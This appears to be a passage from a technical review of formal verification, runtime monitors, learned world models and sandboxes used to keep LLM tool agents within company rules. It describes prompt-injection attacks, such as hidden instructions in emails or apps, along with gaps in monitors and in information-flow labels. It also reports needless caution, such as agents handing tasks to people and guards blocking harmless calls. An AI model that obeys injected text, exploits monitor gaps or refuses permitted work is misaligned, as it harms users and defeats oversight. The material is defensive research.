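Before every cancellation c, a check c′ on the same reservation must have confirmed that the passenger has not flown yet.

The plan is a *guarded transition system*, a kind of flowchart. Its boxes are stages of the task, and its arrows are steps from one stage to the next. Each arrow carries at most one tool call and may have a *guard*, a condition that must be true before the agent can follow it. At each stage s, the verifier keeps a formula Σ(s) that collects everything known about the plan's variables. If an arrow with guard g calls tool a with arguments v, the verifier has to prove

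Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ Pₐ(v),

where Pₐ is the tool's precondition. The known facts and the guard together must imply that the call is valid.

Suppose the invoice agent plans to read an invoice and then pay it. The reading tool's contract guarantees an amount above zero, and the payment tool accepts amounts above zero and up to €5,000. The known fact "amount > 0" does not imply "amount ≤ 5,000", and an invoice for €6,000 is a counterexample, so the verifier rejects the plan. If the planner adds the guard "amount ≤ 5,000" to the payment arrow, the implication holds. Larger invoices then need a separate arrow, perhaps to a colleague.

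After each call, the verifier adds the tool's postcondition to the known facts. Where two branches of the plan meet, it records only that the facts from one branch or the other are true. It also proves that the plan cannot get stuck by showing that at least one guard is true at every stage before the plan ends. If the guards were "amount < 5,000" and "amount > 5,000", an invoice for exactly €5,000 would satisfy neither, and the plan would get stuck.

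He and colleagues illustrate the check with a faulty plan for cancelling a reservation:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours have passed since the booking.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, cancel. Otherwise, refuse.

The two guards in step 3 cover every possible number of hours, so the plan cannot get stuck. But it never checks whether the passenger has already flown. The verifier keeps an imaginary log of the calls along each path through the plan. On the path that ends in a cancellation, the log contains one cancellation and no flown-status check, but the formula requires an earlier check c′. The verifier therefore rejects the plan and names the rule it breaks, and the planner gets up to eight attempts to repair the plan. A correct version checks the flown status before it calculates the hours. The airline's software would not have caught the mistake, because its cancellation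 tool carries out any cancellation it receives.

The verifier is an existing program called Dafny. It can check every path through a plan because Soteria rejects plans with loops, so the number of paths is finite and each path ends. This also lets it check some "eventually" rules, because "eventually" then means "before the path ends". For example, one benchmark requires the agent to read back every file it writes, and the verifier confirms that every successful path includes the read. However, the proof applies to the plan, so it doesn't guarantee that the read happens if the agent crashes after writing a file.

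The language model that carries out the plan may also depart from it, so Soteria adds a runtime monitor. Before each tool call, the monitor checks the call's precondition and the rules against the real trace. After the call, it aborts the task if the result violates the postcondition. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan for a permitted next step.

### What Soteria achieved

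He and colleagues tested the system on 207 tasks with four language models: 50 tasks at an imaginary airline, 114 at an online shop, and 43 longer ones from a benchmark called Toolathlon, which involve files, documents and a command line. With Soteria, no run broke a rule. The best result for any other method was 93 percent of tasks without a violation. Safe success rates varied far more. The table gives the percentage for the best alternative, followed by the percentage for Soteria:

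| Model | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

The induction leads us to expect the perfect compliance score, because the researchers counted violations of the same rules that the monitor enforced. The score shows that the monitor works as designed, but it is not evidence that the rules capture the airline's policy.

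The success rates are more informative, because the agent also had to complete the task. Much of Opus's gain at the shop came from less needless caution. Without a plan, it made the required order change in only 57 percent of the tasks that needed one, and in 23 tasks it explicitly handed the customer over to a person. With a plan that named the next call, it always made the change.

He and colleagues conclude that agents can be made safer without becoming less useful, but the Toolathlon results only partly support this. Without any guard, Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks but broke a rule in 8 of them. With Soteria it completed 8, all within the rules, so safe completions rose from 5 to 8 while total completions fell. Soteria's advantage over the best rule-based monitor is also uncertain for one of the weaker models, GPT-5.4-mini. In five runs on the airline tasks, with three planning attempts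 instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8 percent and the monitor 48.0 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals.

Comparing the system's parts shows that the guarantee comes from the monitor. With verified plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini still committed 12 violations on the airline tasks because it did not always follow the plan. Adding the monitor eliminated all of them. The plan mainly helps the agent finish, and it adds to the cost. On the airline tasks, Opus cost about 80 cents per task with Soteria and 32 cents without any guard.

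### MENTOR: the environment as an opponent

A tool call that breaks no rule can still leave the agent in a position where every later option breaks one. For example, a company might require its agent to submit every payment batch it opens, but forbid it to submit a batch if the bank reports a mismatch between a supplier's name and account number. If the agent opens a batch and the bank then reports a mismatch, the agent will break a rule whether or not it submits the batch. A monitor that checks only for immediate violations would have allowed the agent to open the batch, because doing so broke no rule.

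Anand and colleagues avoid such traps by treating the work as a game between the agent and the environment. The agent chooses a call, and the environment chooses the outcome. The environment is free to return any outcome that the specification allows, so nobody has to estimate how likely each one is. The method for solving such a game works backwards:

1. Mark every position in which a rule is already broken as lost.
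2. Mark a position as lost if it is the environment's turn and at least one outcome leads to a lost position.
3. Mark a position as lost if it is the agent's turn and every available call leads to a lost position.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new position qualifies.

A call is unsafe if it leads to a lost position. In the example, opening the batch before the check is unsafe because "mismatch" is a possible outcome. Opening the batch becomes safe once the bank has confirmed the names.

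Language models translate the rules about order in the company's manual into *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary true-or-false statements. Two formulas for a travel agent are "no booking until the agent has checked the distance" and "eventually a booking succeeds". A program turns the formulas into the game's positions, each of which records what the agent still has to do and what it must avoid.

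The logic works with a limited list of statements, such as "the agent has checked the distance", so it cannot express a condition on every possible price or name. A *constraint solver*, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions or proves that none exist, handles those conditions. In the business-class example, the game allows a flight booking at that point, but the solver finds that the class "business" violates the manual. It then searches for permitted values and suggests the same booking in economy.

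A hostile environment could reject every booking, whatever calls the agent makes. MENTOR prevents the agent from finishing while a duty is unfulfilled, but only up to a limit, which was 25 calls in one of the benchmarks. After that, the agent may stop anyway. The safety rules have no such limit, but they depend on interpreting the environment's replies correctly. When a tool replies in ordinary prose, a second language model sorts the reply into one of the categories in the rules, and a wrong category would put the monitor in the wrong position in the game.

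The researchers measured how often an agent succeeded in all five attempts at a task, according to each benchmark's own evaluator. For GPT-5.4 mini, MENTOR raised this rate from 34 to 61 percent on airline tasks and from 21 to 40 percent on shop tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 23 to 26 percent on shop tasks. Small models with downloadable weights gained the most. On a set of banking tasks, MENTOR raised Llama 3.1's rate from 0 to 76 percent. Because these evaluators are independent of MENTOR, the scores also reflect errors in the translated rules, which Soteria's compliance score could not detect.

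The suggestions account for part of the improvement. On the business-class task, a monitor called AgentSpec blocked the forbidden booking in 13 of 20 runs but did not propose an alternative. In 5 of those 13 runs, the agent booked no flight. On another task, a guard that uses a language model to judge calls blocked 50 in a row, including harmless lookups, because it misread the manual.

### Agent-C: checking for a possible way to comply

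*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Agent-C, which applies a more lenient test. Developers write rules with words such as Before and After. For example, the agent must identify the customer by email before it retrieves an order, and that customer must own the order. For each proposed call, a solver checks whether the trace so far, with the call added, can still continue in a way that satisfies all the rules. If it can't, Agent-C discards the call and the language model generates another.

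Under this test, the agent could open the payment batch before the name check, because the bank might still report a match. MENTOR's game prevents this by allowing for the worst outcome. The lenient test blocks fewer actions, but it can let an agent reach a state from which it can't finish properly.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace complies with the rules before a call that Agent-C allows, it still complies afterward. The rules can refer to data inside the tools, such as the original payment method for an order, through read-only functions that the tools' developers supply. For such rules, the proof assumes that no other process changes the data. This assumption fails for a company bank account that employees also use.

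In tests at a fictional shop and airline, Agent-C achieved full compliance and usually completed more tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance rose from 77.4 to 100 percent, and its task completion from 71.8 to 75.2 percent. In one adversarial test, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account for a credit card purchase. On its own, Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though its instructions forbade it. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a person.

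### Proofs about permissions

The simplest rules on tool calls are permissions, which depend on who makes a request and what the request would affect. Schneider's analysis confirms that a monitor can enforce them, because a violation is a single forbidden operation. But a large organisation may have hundreds of permission statements, some granting access and others removing it, and nobody can see at a glance what they allow in combination.

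A solver can answer that question before any agent runs. Let A(r) mean that the written policy allows request r, and let B(r) mean that the company intends to allow it. The solver searches for a request that satisfies

A(r) ∧ ¬B(r),

which is a request that gets through although it shouldn't. Suppose the company intends the agent to pay only accounts on the approved list. Its policy contains one statement that allows payments to approved accounts and an old one that allows any payment below €100. The solver would return a counterexample, such as €99 to an account that is not on the list. Once the company deletes the old statement, the solver finds no such request, and that result is a proof for every amount and every account. Amazon's cloud service uses a checker of this kind, called Zelkova, on its customers' access policies.

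The proof holds for any agent, even one under an attacker's control, as long as the software that grants or refuses requests interprets the policy the same way the solver does. But the proof covers each request separately, so it cannot rule out a hundred payments of €99 to an approved account.

### Information flow and the LLMbda calculus

Rules about order and arguments can still allow manipulation. An agent might read the correct account number on the portal, then read an email with hidden instructions and pay an amount that the email influenced. Soteria can require that an argument depend on the result of a particular lookup. Its check confirms that the lookup contributed to the value, but doesn't rule out other influences, such as the email.

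Engineers exclude them by requiring *noninterference*, which means that two runs that differ only in their untrusted inputs must produce the same trusted results. Schneider's monitors cannot enforce this exactly, because it compares one run with another, but they can enforce a stricter rule that implies it. The usual method is to label data. A value from an outsider's email is labeled "untrusted", and so is everything a program computes from it. The payment tool then rejects any account number with that label.

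Labels are easy to get wrong. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found a leak in CaMeL, a well-known defence for agents. In a simplified version of the leak, a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, changes it to false if the secret account balance is low, and then sends an email if "rich" is still true. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never labels the variable as secret and the email goes out. The recipient learns that the balance is high, although no secret value was copied into the message.

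Garby and colleagues designed the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label and every step of a program passes labels on. A conversation with a language model has a label too, so once the model has read an untrusted email, everything it writes in that conversation counts as untrusted. A program can open a separate conversation to read the email and keep the main one from being labeled untrusted.

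They proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, and checked the proof in Lean. Because language models are random, the guarantee compares the probabilities of results. It still lets untrusted input affect whether a program finishes, so these probabilities can differ between two inputs, but by no more than the average chance that a run fails to finish. If 4 percent of runs fail to finish with a harmless email and 6 percent with a malicious one, the probabilities of trusted results can differ by at most 5 percentage points.

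The theorem concerns the influence of data and requires no model of the bank, but it does require correct initial labels. Strict noninterference would make the invoice agent useless, because the amount it must pay comes from a supplier's invoice, which is untrusted. The language therefore includes an explicit command that marks a chosen value as trusted. A reviewer can find every use of this command in the code and ask whether it is justified. In a test on a simulated bank, an agent written in the language resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halves CaMeL's completion rate.

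### What a postcondition assumes about the environment

The case for specifying the interface is strongest for rules that mention only the agent's own calls, such as the €5,000 daily limit. Soteria's proofs also rely on assumptions about how the environment responds to calls, which the verifier makes each time it adds a postcondition to its known facts. A postcondition is therefore a partial dynamics model that covers one tool. Like the cautious models that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, it must allow for every result that can occur.

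He and colleagues state explicitly that their proofs hold only if the contracts describe the tools accurately. In their cancellation example, the contract for the whole plan guarantees that the reservation will end up either cancelled or unchanged. This claim about the airline's database can't be proved from rules on calls alone, because it depends on the cancellation tool's contract, which guarantees that the tool really cancels.

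The runtime check catches some false postconditions. If the tool returns a reservation that is still active, Soteria aborts the task. But the check runs after the call, when the effect may already be permanent, and it can examine only what the reply contains. For example, a contract might state that GitHub's tool server creates private repositories by default, which is false for the older of Kim and Kang's two versions. The monitor could detect the mistake only after the repository was public, and only if the reply included its visibility.

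Postconditions also go out of date. If a portal returns a supplier's account number at 9:00 and the supplier changes banks at 9:01, the trace still correctly records what the portal returned, but the number is no longer the supplier's. Soteria's verifier reasons about the values that tools returned, so its conclusions about the trace remain valid after such a change. Applying those conclusions to the supplier requires the further assumption that nothing has changed since the lookup.

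## The case for learned world models

Someone has to write each postcondition, and it covers only what its author thought of. With a *learned world model*, engineers instead collect records of agents at work and train a model to predict what the environment returned after each action, so no one has to describe the bank, the portal or the operating system by hand. A guard can then use the model to predict the result of a tool call before the call runs.

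### Predicting the next observation

For software environments, most such models are language models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a *language world model* as a text generator that predicts the next observation from the interaction history and the agent's current action. In notation close to that of *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026),

ôₜ₊₁ ~ p( · | d, o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ).

Here d is a description of the environment, the o's are the observations so far, the a's are the actions, and p is the trained model. The hat on ôₜ₊₁ marks a prediction, and ~ means that the prediction is sampled from the model's probability distribution over possible continuations.

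Engineers train a world model on recorded sessions, cutting each session after an action and giving the model everything up to that point. The model assigns a probability to the text that the environment returned next, and the training program adjusts the model to raise that probability. After many repetitions, the model can imitate a terminal, a tool's reply or a web page. Models for graphical interfaces can also predict the next screen as an image. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes models that predict it as web code that a browser can display.

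A guard uses the model in four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The world model predicts the result.
3. A checker compares the prediction with the safety rules.
4. The guard either runs the action or rejects it and explains why.

The dynamics model f returns the next state, but a language world model predicts what the agent will see. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* gives the example of deleting a file, which changes the state but may produce no informative output. A prediction of "no output" would then be correct but would not show that the file was gone. The language world model also returns only one likely result, whereas the cautious models that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend cover every possible result.

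Some facts are also missing from any training data. A model can learn from past sessions that the supplier portal replies with an account number in a certain format, but not which number a supplier will enter next month.

### Harm that arrives later

The best argument for learned models is that rules written in advance miss delayed harm. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to set up a Python project. The project needs a newer version of Python, so the agent upgrades the operating system's version. The upgrade solves the immediate problem and looks harmless, but package managers and other critical services depend on the old version, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system.

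A rule against upgrading the system's Python would prevent this, but only if someone had thought to write it. MENTOR's game also looks ahead, but only over outcomes listed in its specification. A large language model can draw on what it learned in training about how computers behave, including consequences that no one put in a rule.

SafePred turns this knowledge into a guard for agents that operate a computer. Before any task begins, a language model converts safety documents into a list of policies and merges duplicates. The list also includes a general policy that every action must serve the user's goal. The guard then repeats a loop:

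1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The world model receives the action, a text description of the screen, the user's goal, the policies, the current plan and up to seven recent steps.
3. It predicts the immediate change on the screen. It also predicts the action's effect on the rest of the task, such as whether the action creates an obstacle that the agent cannot undo.
4. It lists the policies that these consequences would violate, and a fixed rule converts the list into a risk score.
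5. If the score is at or below a threshold, the action runs. Otherwise, the guard explains the problem and suggests an alternative. The agent revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a maximum number of attempts.

Chen and colleagues used Qwen3-Max, a general-purpose language model, as the world model in their main comparison. One prompt covers the prediction, the judgement of risk and the advice, so a single misunderstanding can affect all three. They also trained a smaller model on about 1,500 examples, using larger models' predictions as the targets rather than records of what happened.

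They tested SafePred with an agent based on GPT-4o. OS-Harm covers desktop programs and includes both attacks and the agent's own mistakes. WASP tests whether web agents obey malicious instructions on the pages they read. HarmonyGuard, the comparison system, also checks each action against policies but does not predict consequences. The table gives percentages of tasks:

| Guard | OS-Harm: no violation | OS-Harm: safe success | WASP: no violation | WASP: safe success |
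|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 51.2 |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0 | 23.0 | 92.9 | 67.9 |
| SafePred | 99.0 | 34.0 | 97.6 | 96.4 |

These gains are large, but they barely test the argument about delayed harm. Chen and colleagues classify every WASP attack as a short-term risk. Only 44 OS-Harm tasks carry a long-term risk, and the unguarded agent already complied with the policies in 41 of them. SafePred raised this to 44. A simple safety instruction in the agent's prompt also raised it to 44, but the agent then completed only one of the tasks. It completed 10 with no guard and about 11 with SafePred. The figure of 11 comes from subtracting the agent's short-term successes from its total, because the 35 percent that the paper prints for these tasks is the success rate for all of OS-Harm. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks represent delayed harm poorly.

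OS-Harm tasks also took three times as long with SafePred as with no guard, about 233 seconds each instead of 79. HarmonyGuard was just as slow.

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan et al., 2026) applies the same idea to phones. The guard first screens the user's instruction, then predicts in words the result of each tap and labels it safe or unsafe. Screening the instruction alone is not enough, because 136 of the 150 high-risk tasks in the tests began with a harmless request, such as checking the latest post in a photo app. In one case, the app contained a hidden instruction to buy 100 Nvidia shares, and SeerGuard stopped the agent before it opened the trading app.

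With a small open model as the agent, SeerGuard cut the share of high-risk tasks the agent carried out from about 43 to 13 percent. The share of low-risk tasks the agent completed also fell, from about 42 to 34 percent. These rates follow from the combined scores that Yu and colleagues report. On yes-or-no questions about the next screen, the world model was right 76.2 percent of the time, and people were right 83.2 percent of the time.

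### How errors accumulate

To foresee harm many steps away, a world model can feed its own predictions back in as if they were real observations. Suppose each prediction is correct with probability 0.99 and errors are independent. The chance that n predictions in a row contain no error is 0.99ⁿ:

| Steps | Chance of no error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |

If errors are independent, the model would need an accuracy of about 99.95 percent per step to predict 100 steps without an error 95 percent of the time. If errors tend to occur together, more runs may be free of them, but a certificate could not rely on this without evidence. Without assuming independence, one can only add up the risks of each step. For 100 steps at 1 percent each, this gives an uninformative upper limit of 100 percent on the chance of an error.

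The calculation stops at the first error. After that, the model predicts from a history that never happened, so later errors may become more likely. But some errors, such as a misspelled page title, may have no effect on the task, while others, such as a wrong balance, can affect every later payment.

How closely a learned world model matches reality depends heavily on the type of environment. *From Word to World* (2025) reports 96 percent consistency between simulation and reality in ALFWorld, a text-based household game, for a model trained for the purpose. In a more open-ended environment, consistency with one agent was only 56 percent, but it rose to nearly 100 percent when the simulation started from real search results.

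Predictions also become less accurate as runs get longer. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) compares two types of model by checking whether their predictions keep track of the environment's state. The pass rate fell from 96.8 percent in the first five steps to 91.7 percent after step 25 for one type, and from 96.1 to 89.4 percent for the other.

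A guard can avoid this accumulation by predicting only one step and then waiting for the real result. That is enough to catch a payment to the wrong account, but not damage that appears 50 steps later. Delayed harm is the main reason to use a learned model, but it is also where step-by-step predictions are least reliable. SafePred's world model therefore gives a general judgement of an action's long-term effects without simulating the intermediate steps. This avoids the accumulation, but the judgement is harder to check because there is no predicted sequence of states to compare with what actually happens.

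High average accuracy can also mislead when an agent chooses actions by their predicted outcomes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a guard wrongly clears 5 percent of harmful actions, and an agent proposes a new harmful variant after each rejection. If the guard's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten variants passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Explaining each rejection, as SafePred does, may lead the agent to a safe alternative, but repeated harmful proposals still raise the chance that one passes.

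### Which commands a world model gets wrong

Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026), in *False Prophets*, measured how world models perform on difficult cases. They had a language model write 700 short terminal scripts, 100 in each of seven categories, and ran each script in a sandbox to obtain the true result. They then tested the Qwen-AgentWorld model and Meta's Code World Model (CWM). Each had to predict the script's exact output and its *exit code*, a number that indicates whether the script succeeded. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions:

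| Category | Qwen: exit code | Qwen: output | CWM: exit code | CWM: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading code | 100 | 91 | 90 | 31 |
| Injected instructions | 100 | 96 | 99 | 55 |
| Very long output | 87 | 25 | 26 | 16 |
| Run time | 72 | 48 | 56 | 31 |
| Non-determinism | 94 | 31 | 92 | 9 |
| Unknown configuration | 95 | 41 | 85 | 9 |
| Live external state | 87 | 5 | 93 | 11 |
| All scripts | 91 | 48 | 77 | 23 |

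An overall exit-code accuracy of 91 percent is only slightly better than always predicting success, which would have scored 87 percent because 612 of the 700 scripts finished without an error. CWM scored below 87 percent. The other 88 scripts failed or exceeded their time or memory limits. Qwen predicted the correct exit code for about 41 of them, and CWM for about two. Both models are biased towards predicting success, which is the most dangerous bias for a guard.

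Imgrund and colleagues consider three of the categories fixable in principle. In one, the code resembles a familiar algorithm but does something else. In another, comments in the script contain instructions to the model. Qwen already handles both well. The third is very long output, where the models lose count or repeat themselves endlessly. Better training could help with these faults.

The other four categories have more fundamental causes:

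- **Run time.** Turing's result about whether programs stop also rules out an algorithm that predicts every program's run time. In practice, the models did much worse than this limit requires. When Imgrund and colleagues reran scripts with an hour to finish, both models underestimated the run time in 95 percent of cases. CWM predicted less than a second for 90 percent of the scripts.
- **Non-determinism.** If several processes run at once, their order can change from one run to the next. Qwen tended to predict the order in which the script listed them.
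- **Unknown configuration.** A model may know what a command does in one version of a program but not which version is installed. In one case, both models correctly interpreted a new option, but the test machine had an older release that rejected it.
- **Live external state.** Nothing in a script reveals whether a network connection is up at that moment. Both models predicted an active connection on a machine where the one in question did not exist.

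A missing setting can cause serious harm. In an example from Imgrund and colleagues, a script deletes old files from a folder whose location is stored in a variable. The world model predicts a normal clean-up because the variable is set on the service where such scripts usually run. On the agent's machine the variable is empty, so the command deletes system programs instead.

The scripts were deliberately difficult, so these figures do not estimate accuracy in everyday work. The test also required an exact match, although a guard can often make the right decision from a prediction that doesn't match exactly. Still, the invoice agent always depends on live external state, and the bank's queue and fraud checks never appear in the history the world model receives.

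The agent can remove some of the uncertainty before the prediction. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that it look up the current date or generate any random numbers itself, give these values to the world model, and then force the real run to use the same ones. They also recommend supplying details of the operating system, limiting the time and memory of the real run, and making several predictions to reveal non-determinism. However, making several predictions can't establish that the list of outcomes is complete.

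Another option is to have the language model write a program that simulates the environment. *Agentic World Modeling* describes a system that converts the rules of a game and records of play into Python code for the legal moves and their effects. Such code is an explicit formal model that engineers can read, test and even verify, but the company still has to establish that it matches the real system.

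### Plausible predictions and poor decisions

Even a correct prediction may omit the fact that matters for safety. *BEYOND PLAUSIBLE PREDICTION* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to install a software update from an unverified source. The prediction "the update will be installed successfully" is plausible and probably true, but it leaves out that the source is unverified, which is the reason to block the action.

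Their benchmark, SafeWebWorld, tests whether predictions support the right decision. Each case contains a goal, a security policy, a web page and a proposed action. The model must predict the result, name the evidence that matters for security and choose one of three decisions. "Execute" is correct if the policy permits the action, "ask" if someone first has to clarify the user's authority or intent, and "block" if the policy forbids the action in any case.

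People judged 86.1 percent of 3,000 predictions from ten open models to be plausible. In the unsafe cases from the same sample, however, the models recovered only 23 to 38 percent of the relevant evidence, as measured by the words they shared with a reference answer. Their decisions were often poor too. The table gives results for five models on 300 cases, as percentages:

| Model | Unsafe actions executed | Correct "ask" decisions | Correct "block" decisions |
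|---|---|---|---|
| WebSynthesis-Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| WebWorld-8B | 6.3 | 0.0 | 92.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.4 | 87.8 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 11.3 | 14.6 | 87.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12.9 | 4.9 | 82.9 |

WebSynthesis, a model built to simulate websites, executed no unsafe actions, but it also blocked every action that only required asking the user a question. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 would have carried out more than a tenth of the unsafe actions. Hu and colleagues caution that the commercial models ran with different settings, so the table is not a fair ranking.

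For the invoice agent, "the bank accepts the payment of €4,200" is a plausible prediction whether the account number came from the portal or from an email. But the company's policy may be to execute the payment if the number came from the portal and to ask a colleague if it came from an email. A checker that receives only the prediction cannot tell which case applies.

Training models to report the evidence did not solve the problem. Llama's recovery of evidence rose from 23 to 88 percent, but its share of correct "ask" decisions fell from 74 to 0.5 percent. Hu and colleagues found that the model's internal scores still contained much of the information needed to separate "ask" from "block". A simple formula combining two models' scores raised average accuracy across the three decisions to 96 percent. But on 30 sets of three cases that differed only in authorisation, it got all three right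 just 9 percent of the time.

SafeWebWorld is also limited because more than half of its test cases are synthetic and people judged whether predictions were plausible, not whether they came true.

### ProbGuard: estimating the risk from traces

None of these guards comes with a statistical guarantee. *Conformal prediction* can provide one by using past errors to set a margin around new predictions. Another approach is to learn a model small enough for a computer to calculate the probability of harm exactly.

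*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach, using a *Markov chain*, a list of states with a probability for each move between them. Engineers choose a few yes-or-no questions that matter for safety. Each combination of answers is one abstract state, and at least one state counts as unsafe. The program estimates the probabilities by counting moves in recorded traces.

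Suppose the company has 154 traces of its invoice agent. The agent begins each one with the supplier's account number "unchecked", and a payment to an unchecked account is unsafe. The traces contain these moves:

| From | To | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | Checked | 150 | 75% |
| Unchecked | Unchecked | 40 | 20% |
| Unchecked | Unsafe payment | 10 | 5% |
| Checked | Safe payment | 144 | 96% |
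| Checked | Unchecked (new details arrive) | 6 | 4% |

Let u be the probability of an eventual unsafe payment from "unchecked", and c the same probability from "checked". Each equals the average over the possible next moves:

u = 0.05 + 0.20u + 0.75c

c = 0.04u

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.77u = 0.05, so u is about 6.5 percent and c about 0.26 percent. The chance of staying safe is 93.5 percent before the check and 99.7 percent after it. With a threshold of 95 percent, ProbGuard would intervene while the account is unchecked. It can stop the agent or add a warning to the agent's prompt.

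Counting alone would assign zero probability to any move that never occurred in the traces, so ProbGuard can add one to the count of every move the engineers consider possible. If "checked" had three possible next moves and one of them never occurred in 150 visits, that move's estimated probability would be 1/153, or about 0.7 percent.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household robots controlled by GPT-4o mini. Without a monitor, 40.6 percent of runs were unsafe and the robots completed 59.4 percent of tasks. When ProbGuard stopped any run whose estimated chance of staying safe fell below 90 percent, unsafe runs dropped to 2.6 percent, but completed tasks dropped to 10.4 percent. When it gave warnings instead of stopping runs, 14.1 percent of runs were unsafe and the robots completed 47.7 percent of tasks.

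The statistical claim is about the accuracy of the estimate. Let P be the true probability that a run stays safe and P̂ the one calculated from the learned chain. With enough traces,

Pr(|P̂ − P| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

The researchers use ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. These values mean that if someone repeatedly collected fresh traces and learned a new chain from them, the estimate would be within 10 percentage points of the true value at least 95 percent of the time. An estimate of 93.5 percent would be compatible with a true value as low as 83.5 percent. To be confident that the true value is at least 90 percent, the company would have to require an estimate of 100 percent.

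"True" here refers to a Markov chain with the same abstract states. The claim therefore assumes that the current abstract state contains everything in the history that affects what happens next. Suppose two agents have both checked the account, but only one has just read an email with hidden instructions. The chain assigns both a risk of 0.26 percent. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover errors from a poor choice of abstract states.

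The chain also describes the agent and its environment together, because the traces record what a particular agent chose to do. If the company replaces its language model, the probabilities can change, so the company needs new traces. Baheri and Wei's ceiling, by contrast, holds for any language model behind their filter.

Finally, the experiments do not meet the claim's conditions. For the household robots, the claim requires from 530 to about 100,000 traces, depending on the task. The researchers used 30 per task, and they say they aimed to test whether the monitor is useful, not to certify it.

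## The case for testing in simulated environments

The best argument for sandboxes is that they run the program itself, in isolation, instead of predicting what it will do. Imgrund and colleagues could therefore use one to check the predictions of learned world models. The program contains its full transition function f, including odd cases that appear in no contract or training data, so nobody has to write f down.

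An agent can also fail in a sandbox without doing real harm. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), live business tools are poorly suited to finding failures because they limit the number of requests and a test could change real customers' data. In a sandbox, engineers can let an invoice agent pay a fraudster, restore the original state and try again with a different agent. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that a fair comparison of models requires matched conditions like these, and that live tests complement controlled ones but don't replace them.

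Each sandbox run covers one starting state and one sequence of calls, so sandboxes produce test records, not proofs. How useful these records are depends first on how much of the real system the sandbox includes.

### Four kinds of sandbox

| Sandbox | Exact transitions | Invented transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot of the real system | Everything the copied software does | Replies from services outside the copy |
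| Self-hosted web application | Everything, if it runs the original code | The rules behind the buttons, if engineers rebuilt the site |
| Mock service with a database | Calls that match recordings of the real service | Possibly any other call |
| Tools imitated by a language model | None reliably | All replies and changes of state |

**Snapshots** save a system so that engineers can restore it later. *cua-speedrun* (2026), for example, gives agents a full desktop with its applications and a prepared starting state. A snapshot has to include everything that affects what happens next. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a test that ran five copies from each of 24 saved states. When the test restored only the saved data, the copies diverged for 17 of the 24 states in one setting and 22 in another. None diverged when it also restored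 the position of the random number generator. The final grade never differed between copies because the test policy retried until it succeeded, so checking only outcomes would have missed the divergence.

Real software does not always allow such resets. The benchmark WorkArena uses the real business platform ServiceNow, but *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that it runs on remote servers without a deterministic reset.

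**Self-hosted copies** run a web application on the tester's own machines. If the application is open source, the copy can behave exactly like the original. Engineers have to rebuild a commercial site without its source code. *WebHarbor* (2026) instructs a coding agent to explore the live site in a real browser, record its pages and forms, write a local version, fill a database with test users and plausible histories, and freeze it. The copy may look right and still behave differently from the original. *WebAnything* (2026) concludes from its own comparisons that visual similarity does not establish that a copy's functions work.

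The omitted features often matter for safety. The copies in *CUA-Gym* (2026) have no sign-in, make no outside network calls, and replace payment processing with a *stub*, a placeholder that returns a fixed response. An invoice agent could practise filling in the payment form there, but the tests would not show how the bank handles the payment.

**Mock services** accept the same requests as a real service and keep their state in a database. In *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built mocks of Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, document and file services. They compared the mocks with 169 recordings from real accounts, which exposed 11 recurring types of bug, and documented 65 quirks of the real interfaces. Few mock services are checked this thoroughly. In *MultiVerse* (2026), the mock of Google Docs supports 5 of 40 types of editing request, and the researchers compared only the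 calendar with live accounts. A simulated tool can also be too strict. *MCP-Persona* (2026) reports that a basic method of simulating tools often failed on valid requests because it imposed restrictions that the real tools don't have.

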